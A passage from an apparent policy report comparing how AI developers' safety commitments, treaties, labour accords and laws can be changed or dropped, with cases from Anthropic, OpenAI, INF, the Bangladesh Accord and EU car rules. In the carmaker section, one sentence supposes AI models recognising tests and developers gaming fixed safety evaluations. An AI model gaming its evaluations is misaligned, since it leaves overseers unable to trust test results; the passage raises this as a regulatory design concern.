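The trust can't veto an amendment, but it can appoint four of the seven directors, so it could in time choose directors who share its view. However, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could use this power against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

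The publicity rules work better for small changes than for large ones. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. In the change log, Anthropic describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, but doesn't list the end of the pause commitment. The company wasn't hiding this change, which Karnofsky called the biggest in the new policy, but the rule on recording differences wasn't enough to make Anthropic list it in the log.

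California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may therefore change its practice before explaining why. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to the policy may not trigger this rule.

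Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals is even easier to change, because the company says they are not hard commitments. It does promise to try not to lower a goal just because the company has failed to meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. For example, Anthropic finished a system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The archive lets outsiders see whether Anthropic drops its harder goals and keeps the easy ones.

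Some critics think the wording hardly matters when the company can revise it freely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, it rests on trust and people should read it as a plan. This is mostly right, though a plan that needs board approval and a public record is harder to drop than an executive's private plan.

### A pause that no rule required

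Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the day of the company's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

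Eleven days later he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

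The pause is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise didn't mean the company would never pause. Amodei called the delays costly, and Anthropic accepted them when it was newly listed and under pressure from investors. However, it chose a length it could afford. The old commitment would have mattered most if the safeguards had taken years, and a six-week delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in that case. The pause is also outside the policy's amendment procedure, so Amodei could end it without asking the board to amend the policy.

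### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it kept its safeguard requirements but added a clause that lets it adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

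The clause works like a power to suspend the rules, because it lets OpenAI relax a requirement without amending the framework. It is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, since the rival must have released the system. But OpenAI decides whether every condition is met, and it would do so while under pressure from a competitor. OpenAI could also be more protective than a careless rival and still not be very protective.

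The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, compared the documents, which few customers or officials would do, and found another change that was missing from OpenAI's published list. The framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model (copies with extra training for a particular purpose) unless OpenAI planned to release the weights.

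### How states leave treaties

To leave a treaty, a state usually has to follow a procedure the parties agreed in advance. Most modern treaties let a state leave if it gives written notice, often three months to a year ahead. Arms control treaties usually also require the state to describe the events that made it leave. The Council of Europe's AI convention is easier to leave, because a state has to give only about three months' notice and no reason.

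Leaving a treaty can be much harder if it has no exit clause. Under the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty only if every other party consents, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the state must give a year's notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations replied that all the other parties would have to consent. North Korea remains a party today, but this hasn't improved its record on civil rights.

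Leaving a treaty doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier conduct. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, a year after giving notice. Six years later, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings allegedly committed while the country was a member. Some duties also continue after a country leaves. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty protects existing foreign investments for another 20 years. A British oil company sued Italy in 2017 and won about €190 million, although another panel later annulled the award.

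Under an AI treaty, a state that secretly trained a forbidden model could remain liable after it left. But liability would not remove the model, which might still give the state a lead. Inspectors could also keep their access to the state's large data centres for several years. The MIRI draft goes further by making a departing state give up its chips.

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. States made about 5,400 such treaties in that period, so there was fewer than one withdrawal for every three treaties, even though each treaty may have dozens of members. Some of the withdrawals were routine. For instance, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention often leaves the older one automatically.

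Helfer concluded that withdrawal is infrequent but a regular part of how treaties work. The count of withdrawals can't show how well exit clauses restrain states, because states have little reason to leave a treaty that requires nothing of them, a selection problem that Downs and colleagues described. Helfer also argued that an exit clause can help states agree on more demanding terms, because it protects them if the treaty turns out badly. A government deciding whether to halt AI development for decades would probably want that protection.

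### The INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty was binding and had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

From 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspectors could settle the question on site. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice that it would withdraw, and Russia then suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

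New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It was due to last ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years, which they did in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation, although no clause in the treaty allowed this. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but couldn't make Russia accept inspectors. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits.

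The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Its limits lapsed without either country having to give notice, state a reason or make a decision. An expiry date is therefore a weakness in any AI agreement that may prove hard to renew, and the Hollywood writers' contract also had one. An agreement with no expiry date at least forces a party that wants to leave to do so openly.

Supporters of company frameworks can fairly say that legal form didn't save either treaty once a government wanted to leave it. But the INF Treaty lasted 31 years and removed a class of missiles, while Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because missiles changed much more slowly than AI does. It is also hard to know how much the INF Treaty's legal form helped it last, and how much the end of the Cold War did.

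A notice requirement can itself remove the gain from leaving an agreement, as the two-developer game shows. If each number in the game is a month's payoff, a developer that leaves without warning gets 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 1 a month afterwards. If the rival takes six months to respond, the developer that left gains 6 in total compared with staying, then loses 2 every month, so it is worse off by the tenth month. If it has to give six months' notice and obeys the rules in the meantime, the rival can be ready on the day the agreement ends, and leaving brings no gain.

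This argument fails if a short lead can become permanent, as people who fear self-improving AI expect. A party that believed it could win outright in six months would have a strong reason to cheat during the notice period. Notice would then help only if the other side could detect the cheating, so the exit clause would depend on inspectors, like the rest of the treaty.

### Can binding rules keep up?

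The main objection to writing AI rules into a treaty is that they would soon be out of date. This objection is fair when all the parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, as under the Council of Europe's convention.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules for ships on matters such as fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, two-thirds of the member states had to explicitly accept an amendment before it could take effect. Governments took so long to respond that amendments could not be brought into force within a reasonable time.

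The 1974 version reversed the burden with a procedure called tacit acceptance. It works in four steps for most technical rules:

1. A committee open to all the member states adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote.
2. Governments have a fixed period, usually two years and never less than one, in which to object.
3. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of the states object, or states whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
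4. It takes effect six months later for every state that didn't object.

A government that does nothing is therefore bound, and the process can take as little as 18 months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wrote new security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004. Amendments to the treaty's basic articles still need explicit acceptance, so governments can't use the fast procedure to change the core of the agreement.

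The Montreal Protocol allows faster changes. Its parties can tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical already covered by the treaty, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification.

Six months might be fast enough for many AI rules, such as a list of required tests. Eighteen months looks too slow, since Anthropic published seven versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026. Better drafting might have avoided some of those revisions, which corrected wording that had been in force for only a few weeks, but others responded to changes in what models could do. An AI treaty would probably also need an emergency procedure, like the temporary 30-day changes in the MIRI draft.

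Tacit acceptance has also worked in a field where governments broadly want the same thing. In a treaty where only two parties matter, such as one between the United States and China, either could object to every change it disliked. Technical updates might still go through quickly, but a lower limit on training would have to be negotiated each time. The procedure does show that rules can be updated quickly without letting each party rewrite its own duties. For example, a shipping company can't relax the lifeboat rules for itself when a competitor has fewer lifeboats.

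### The rules on change compared

| Change | Notice required | Approval required | Publicity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) | None | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new text by the day it takes effect, and a record of the differences |
| Relaxing safeguards under OpenAI's framework because of a rival (April 2025 version) | None | OpenAI alone | A public acknowledgement |
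| Revising a framework under the Seoul commitments | None | The company alone | The revision and the reasons for it |
| Revising a framework published under SB 53 | None | The developer alone | The new version and a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| Abandoning the White House Accord | None in law | None | None in law |
| Changing a CFIUS agreement | Depends on the agreement | CFIUS | Usually none, because the agreements are confidential |
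| Leaving the Council of Europe convention | About three months | None from the other parties | Formal notice to the Council of Europe, without reasons |
| Leaving the INF Treaty (ended 2019) | Six months | None from the other party | Formal notice to the other party, with reasons |
| Leaving New START (expired 2026) | Three months, or none once it expired | None from the other party | Formal notice to the other party, with reasons |
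| Amending SOLAS technical rules | At least 18 months from adoption to effect | Two-thirds of the governments voting, and too few objections to block it | Formal notice to all member states |

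## Whether negotiation with outsiders held companies to their word in other sectors

A company that needs an outside party's consent to change a promise can still ignore the promise or let it expire. Most AI agreements are too new to show how often this happens, but clothing brands, carmakers and social media platforms have longer records. Some of these companies negotiated promises that an arbitrator could enforce, and others negotiated promises that nobody could, so comparing them helps separate the effect of negotiation from the effect of enforcement.

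### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Auditors checking compliance with Western companies' codes of conduct had visited some of the factories but had not reported that the building was unsafe.

Unions and campaigners had already drafted a stronger agreement. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, Gap helped write it in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead. After the Rana Plaza collapse, dozens of other brands signed a new version within months.

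Brands could choose whether to join the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), but it was legally binding on those that signed. Each brand had to make its suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Brands also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for factory owners. For the first two years, they had to order at least as much from their main suppliers as before, as long as the business was viable and the factories complied. Workers could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe.

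Each brand helped fund the inspections and training in proportion to how much clothing it made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The fees didn't cover repairs, which a brand could support through better prices, loans or direct payments.

A steering committee ran the programme. Companies and unions had up to three seats each, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief inspector who was independent of companies, unions and factories. The committee couldn't interfere with inspections unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks.

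Under the Accord, workers could complain to the inspector in confidence about a dangerous factory. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could take the dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, in which private judges chosen for the case make a binding decision. A court in the brand's home country could enforce that decision. The unions could bring the claim themselves because they had signed the contract. The workers who sued Wal-Mart lost partly because its supply contracts gave them no claim against the company.

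### The company-led Alliance

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. They too promised five years of inspections, repairs and training. Members paid up to $1 million a year, depending on how much they bought, so a large buyer could pay more in fees than under the Accord. Some also offered loans to factories. Critics objected that members had no binding duty to make repairs affordable.

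The Alliance's board included some outsiders, but no union was a party to the agreement. The Alliance could expel a member that broke the rules, but workers and unions couldn't take that member to arbitration for leaving a factory unsafe.

Workers could complain through a 24-hour helpline, whose number was on the back of their identity cards. It received about 6,000 calls a month, according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*. The helplines run by the Accord and the Alliance also took complaints about food, toilets and violence at work. This was useful, and a frightened worker may care more about getting a quick answer than about who signed the agreement.

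### How much each group repaired

By spring 2018, factories had fixed about 84% of the problems found by inspectors under the negotiated Accord and 90% of those found under the company-led Alliance, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. The Alliance's figure was 93% when it closed that December. The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018) reports that 428 factories had finished all the main repairs in their original plans. On these figures, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord.

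However, the comparison is imperfect because brands chose which group to join, and those that accepted arbitration may have treated suppliers differently from those that didn't. The Accord also covered more than twice as many factories. The two groups used the same technical standard, and many factories supplied members of both, so pressure from one group could improve the other's record.

Both groups also stopped their members from buying from factories that made too little progress. Devex reports that the Alliance had dropped 168 factories and the Accord 96, but it seems to have swapped the two groups' supplier totals. With the totals switched back, the Alliance had dropped about a fifth of its factories and the Accord about a twentieth.

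Dropping the factories that have made the fewest repairs can raise a group's average a lot. Suppose a group has 100 factories, of which 80 have made 93% of their repairs and 20 have made only 40%. The average is 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 40 = 82.4%. If the group drops those 20 and stops counting them, the average rises to 93% without any further repairs. Dropping them still gives the other factories an incentive to make repairs, but the workers in the 20 dropped factories may be no safer.

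Factories that the government supervised did much worse than those under the Accord or the Alliance. By February 2018, only 14% of the 754 factories still in the government's programme had fixed more than half of their problems. This gap is far larger than the one between the Accord and the Alliance, which suggests that inspections backed by the threat of lost orders matter a lot, whether or not a union signs. But many of the government's factories were smaller and had less money for repairs, so supervision probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

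The best causal evidence comes from the economist Laura Boudreau's study of 84 factories. The Alliance's buyers pressed a random half of them to strengthen the joint safety committees of workers and managers that Bangladeshi law already required. The pressure strengthened the committees and slightly improved safety. A company-led scheme can therefore change what suppliers do. The experiment can't show whether union signatures would have added anything, because all the factories belonged to the Alliance.

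### The two arbitrations

The Accord's extra power is clearer when a brand, rather than a factory, is at fault. In 2016 the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI, both Accord signatories, began arbitrations against two fashion brands. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the unions alleged that the brands had breached their duties to make suppliers meet the repair deadlines and to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable.

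The cases moved slowly, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). The unions filed the first claim on 8 July 2016, but the three arbitrators were not in place until February 2017. In September they ruled that the unions had met the conditions for arbitration, and they kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled before the main hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

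IndustriALL announced that the second brand had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands had carried out their settlements by July 2018, when the arbitrators closed the cases.

The $2 million works out at less than $13,500 per factory, while a full set of structural and fire repairs could cost hundreds of thousands. Still, the brand would probably not have paid it without the claim. The brand's name was kept secret, which may have made it easier to settle, but it also meant that customers couldn't punish the brand and that its reputation played little part in the outcome.

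The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, so the cases left no ruling on how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable.

### Renewals and departures

The Alliance closed after its five-year term, and its members said they would hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. Unions and brands renewed the Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The wider agreement, now called the International Accord, had 300 signatories in September 2026, the most in its history.

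Neither the Bangladeshi state nor the factory owners had signed the Accord, and in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the programme's local office to close. After long negotiations, a new national body run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in June 2020. The brands kept their duties to the unions, but factory owners gained a say in how their own factories were inspected.

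By the end of August 2026, the Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories, which had made 81% of their required repairs on average, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. That is slightly below the 2018 figure, but the list of factories has changed and later inspections found new problems, so the drop doesn't show that safety has got worse. Even so, hundreds of factories still have unrepaired hazards after 13 years of binding duties, according to the International Accord's own *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*.

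Brands can also leave when an agreement expires. The Accord expanded to Pakistan in 2023, where 143 brands signed the first agreement. When it came up for renewal in January 2026, more than 100 immediately signed again, but four said they wouldn't, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*. Hugo Boss said its own audits would continue. It had no obligations to the unions under the expired agreement, so they could only campaign.

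The campaign seems to have worked. TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026) reports that the company reversed its decision after months of criticism. The agreement couldn't keep Hugo Boss from leaving, but its inspections had found blocked exits and poor fire protection at the company's Pakistani suppliers, and leaving became embarrassing when campaigners pointed to these findings.

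The Pakistan agreement will now renew automatically until the end of 2029. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026 unless brands and unions negotiate a new one, and in September they were still preparing for talks.

### Global framework agreements

Unions have also signed agreements with single companies. In a global framework agreement, a multinational and a global union federation agree in writing on minimum labour standards for the company's operations worldwide, and often for its suppliers. The French food company now called Danone signed one of the earliest in the late 1980s.

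A company can write a code of conduct alone, check its own compliance and change the code when it likes. If it signs a framework agreement with a union, the union can object to changes and take a complaint from a local workplace to head office. But few of these agreements provide for binding arbitration, so if head office rejects the complaint, the union can usually only campaign or withdraw from the agreement.

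Lawyers disagree about whether the agreements are binding. No international statute governs them, so much depends on which country's law applies. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it states in writing that it is, whereas in Sweden such agreements normally bind both sides. It is also unclear how far a federation based in Geneva can make a contract on behalf of a Cambodian worker who may not belong to any union.

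Avelar Pereira (2021), in *Global Framework Agreements*, studied how the agreements signed by the clothing companies H&M and Inditex worked in Cambodia. She interviewed people on several sides and found that they used the agreements, sometimes outside the official procedures, but with varying results in enforcement. She also found distrust between the parties and too little effort to tell people what the agreements contained. Christina Niforou, who studied two Spanish multinationals in Latin America, likewise described a gap between global promises and local practice.

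These findings concern only a few companies, but the problem is easy to understand. A factory manager can't follow an agreement that head office never explained, and a local union can't complain under one it has never seen. Managers also face pressure, often from the same head office that signed the agreement, to fill orders cheaply.

H&M and Inditex had also signed the Bangladesh Accord. They accepted arbitration over building safety in one country, where inspectors had a detailed list of repairs, but made looser commitments on a much wider range of rights worldwide. Companies may be more willing to accept strict enforcement when they can estimate what compliance will cost.

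### A newsroom contract with AI rules

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News negotiated one of the first American media contracts with enforceable rules on AI. The contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that could materially change people's jobs or lead to layoffs. If the company used AI to gather news, it also had to follow its own ethical standards and keep a human in charge.

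The union filed grievances in August 2024 over two products. One published live summaries of political events, including the Democratic convention. The other, a report-builder for paying subscribers, generated 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' work. An arbitrator held a hearing in July 2025 and ruled for the union that November.

The arbitrator found that Politico had given neither notice nor an opportunity to bargain, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The company had put the live summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. The reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors". This is the union's account of the ruling, so it stresses the findings in the union's favor.

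The ruling left open what Politico had to do next, and the two sides negotiated for months until the company agreed to close the report-builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union thus won more than the notice, bargaining and oversight that the contract had promised.

The ruling took 15 months, and the report-builder apparently stayed in use throughout. A flawed policy report can be corrected or withdrawn later, but a dispute over a dangerous AI model would need a much faster procedure.

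### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, negotiated with the European Commission, which wanted a large cut in carbon dioxide emissions from cars. ACEA promised to reduce the average for its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, with no penalties for missing the target. New cars sold in the European Union in 1995 had averaged about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers later made the same promise for 2009.

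The commitment was precise, and governments collected figures every year, so anyone could see whether the industry was on course. The European companies met its interim range of 165–170 grams for 2003. But the commitment applied to the industry as a whole, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars had no target of its own and could hope that others would bring down the average. The only threat was that the Commission would propose a law if the industry missed the target.

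New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008. The industry had cut emissions by 32 grams, about 70% of the 46 it had promised. Buyers wanted larger and more powerful cars, which cancelled out some of the gains from better engines. Some of the reduction would have happened without the promise, because high fuel taxes and the growing popularity of diesel engines also pushed emissions down.

By early 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would miss its target, and said it would legislate. In 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that required new cars to average 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and applied in full from 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed by more than a few grams had to pay €95 for each additional gram, for every car it sold. A company that sold a million cars and missed by ten grams could owe hundreds of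 millions of euros.

New cars met the 130-gram average by 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 grams in 2015. Official emissions fell roughly twice as fast after 2007 as before. These figures are weaker evidence for penalties than they appear, because they came from laboratory tests that carmakers had learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Between those years, the average fell from about 170 to 120 grams in the laboratory but, by those estimates, only from about 185 to 170 grams on the road.

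The penalty gave companies a reason to do well on the measurement, and regulators had chosen one that was easy to game. An AI law that fined developers for failing a fixed set of safety tests could lead them to game the tests too, especially if models can tell when someone is testing them.

The carmakers faced surprisingly mild consequences for missing their original promise. The new limit was only 10 grams below the target they had missed, and they had until 2015 to meet it in full, seven years after the original deadline. They also had time to influence the law. If the consequences of failure are usually this mild, the threat of legislation gives companies little incentive to keep a voluntary promise.

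### X and the EU disinformation code

Unlike the carmakers, who stayed in their agreement but missed the target, Twitter (now X) left the EU's code of practice on disinformation. It had signed the first version in 2018, alongside Facebook and Google, and a stronger one in June 2022. The signatories wrote the stronger version to follow guidance from the European Commission. In it they promised, among other things, to stop people from making money by spreading falsehoods, label political advertisements, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data.

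Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the company left the code in May 2023. The code set no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible, replied that the company could not escape its legal obligations.

He was referring to the Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect that August. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also publish a searchable archive of advertisements and give qualified researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The act doesn't ban disinformation in general or force a platform to join the code.

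The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 for its misleading blue verification badges, poor advertising archive and obstruction of researchers. X has challenged the fine in court. The Commission had not yet decided whether X was doing enough about illegal content and manipulation, a question closer to the purpose of the code X had left.

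So leaving the code didn't free X from everything in it, because the law had close equivalents to the promises about advertisements and data. Breaches of those legal duties were the easiest to prove. The vaguer duty to reduce harm to public debate was much harder to enforce, even with a powerful regulator and a large possible fine.

The EU's disinformation code also weakened somewhat as it moved closer to law. In 2025 the European Commission made it an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which exposes signatories to annual audits of their compliance. Before the change, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and other platforms also cut back their commitments. An outside negotiator can ask for firmer commitments, but companies that can refuse parts of a code can respond by promising less.

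### The cases compared

The table sorts these cases by whether outsiders negotiated the promise and whether an outsider could enforce it. It also includes a few earlier cases for comparison.

| | An outsider could enforce it | No outsider could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiated with outsiders** | Bangladesh Accord: most repairs made, and two claims settled. Politico contract: both AI tools withdrawn. CFIUS agreements: T-Mobile paid $60 million | Carmakers' 1998 promise: about 70% of the promised cut. 2022 disinformation code: X left without a penalty. Most global framework agreements: mixed results |
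| **Not negotiated with outsiders** | EU car regulation of 2009: official target met early, with much smaller gains on the road. Digital Services Act: X fined €120 million | The Alliance: 93% of repairs made. INPO: intrusive inspections, with a regulator behind them. Responsible Care: no visible benefit to membership |

The lower left contains laws because companies seldom let outsiders enforce promises that the companies wrote alone. Framework agreements are hard to place because courts in some countries might enforce them.

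Negotiated commitments without enforcement have a poor record in other sectors. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety did more to hold companies to their word than the carmakers' emissions agreement or the EU disinformation code, although no union had signed it. Its members sent inspectors into factories and stopped buying from those that failed, whereas chemical companies assessed themselves under Responsible Care.

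Enforceable agreements gave the people on the other side some recourse when a company broke its word, which is a good reason to prefer them. They may not have led companies to attempt anything harder, because companies tend to accept an arbitrator only when they expect they can afford to comply. The evidence is also limited to a handful of well-known cases, which differ in several ways besides negotiation and enforcement.

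### What carries over to AI developers

The Accord worked because the unions had a continuing interest in the factories, the right to bring a claim and the money to hire lawyers. No comparable group represents the people a dangerous AI model might harm. AI developers' employees could form a union, but American law generally requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, not over which products to release. A developer could still agree to a clause on AI safety, as Politico did on ethical standards, but its employees couldn't force it to negotiate one.

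Large customers, such as a government or a group of banks, could also refuse to buy from any developer that didn't accept independent inspections, much as clothing brands refuse to buy from unsafe factories. But a brand that drops one factory in Bangladesh can choose from thousands of others, while only a few companies make the most capable AI models. A customer that dropped one of these companies might have to accept a worse product, and if all the leading developers refused inspections, it would have no equally good alternative.

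Clothing brands also bore only part of the Accord's costs. A brand paid at most $500,000 a year in fees, and factory owners had to arrange the repairs, with whatever help they could negotiate. An AI developer that pauses bears the cost itself and may lose its lead to a rival. The Accord is therefore good evidence that companies will sign and renew an enforceable promise when its cost is moderate, but much weaker evidence about promises that threaten a company's main business.

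Engineers also know how to check whether a column can hold up a building. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model is safe, so an arbitrator in an AI dispute would often have to choose between experts who disagree about both the danger and the company's conduct.

Speed would also be a problem, because the Accord's arbitrators took almost seven months just to be seated. A contract with an AI developer would need someone already appointed who could delay a release immediately, with the developer free to appeal afterwards. A ruling won a year after the developer published a dangerous model's weights would be pointless, because nobody could recall the copies.

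The Bangladesh Accord's inspection system would be easier to copy than its arbitration. Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and can decide what the auditor sees. The six signatories could instead pay into a common fund, as the clothing brands did, and let a committee they don't control appoint one chief inspector for all of them. The inspector would choose when to visit and publish the findings within weeks, with any dangerous technical details removed. The companies can easily afford this, but they would find it harder to give up the right to choose who inspects them, as the brands did after Rana Plaza.

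## Whether putting a commitment into national and state law makes it harder to drop

A legislature can take away a company's right to choose its own inspectors without the company's consent. It can also turn other promises into legal duties by passing an implementing measure such as a statute. That can make a promise enforceable, and may make it last longer, because the company can no longer cancel it alone.

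### How a law could add durability

A law is harder to drop than a company commitment, most obviously because more people have to agree to repeal it. Anthropic's board could remove the company's pause commitment by itself. To repeal a US federal statute, the House and Senate must both pass the repeal and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Opponents in the Senate can also block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

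Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 30% chance of favouring repeal in a given year. If a single body with those odds could drop the commitment alone, the chance of it disappearing within five years would be about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If all three must agree and each decides independently, the chance is 2.7% a year (0.3^3) and about 13% over five years. But politicians don't decide independently, and when one party controls both chambers and the presidency, the yearly chance could be much closer to 30%.

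The bodies that would have to agree to repeal a law also have to agree to pass it, so the law that passes may be weak. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought its strict rules could burden the state's AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. An analysis by the California Legislature calls SB 1047's successor, SB 53, "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

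People who work with a law also gain a stake in keeping it. Regulators build careers on enforcing it, companies hire compliance staff, and a company that has paid to comply wants its competitors to pay too. These interests don't always save a law. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect clean-energy tax credits that had brought investment to many of their districts, but Congress cut many of the credits that July.

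Courts can enforce a legal duty even when the current government has lost interest in it, as long as someone has the right to sue. If only a public official can sue, the duty may go unenforced without being repealed, because the official can ignore breaches or the legislature can cut the enforcement budget.

### The Montreal Protocol and the Kigali amendment

Ozone and climate policy offer a good test of these ideas, because the United States wrote the ozone treaty into federal law and mostly left the climate one to presidents. In 1990, Congress implemented the Montreal Protocol by amending the Clean Air Act, and specified that the stricter rule applies if the two conflict. A company that illegally makes or imports an ozone-depleting chemical can therefore face penalties in an American court.

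Many companies replaced those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the following decades.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already tried to restrict HFCs without a new statute. In 2015 it used its powers under the ozone law to ban them in some products, such as aerosols and new car air conditioners. Two manufacturers sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA couldn't make companies that had switched to HFCs switch again, because Congress had given it power only to replace substances that deplete ozone. The agency's officials agreed with the aim of the Kigali amendment but had no law that covered it.

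Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020. The Act cuts the production and import of HFCs by 85% by 2036, as the Kigali amendment requires of the United States. The EPA gives companies allowances, and a company can't lawfully make or import HFCs without them. President Trump signed the Act as part of a large spending bill, less than two months after he took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The Senate didn't approve the Kigali amendment until 2022, by 69 votes to 27, so the Act was law before the United States took on the treaty duty that it carries out.

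The Act's main target, an 85% cut in HFCs, survived Trump's return to office. In 2025 the EPA proposed to relax several deadlines for new equipment to stop using the most harmful HFCs. The agency could reconsider those deadlines because it had set them by regulation, but it had no power to change the 85% target, which Congress had written into the statute. An AI law could similarly put a duty to have outside inspections in the statute and a list of tests in regulations that officials can update.

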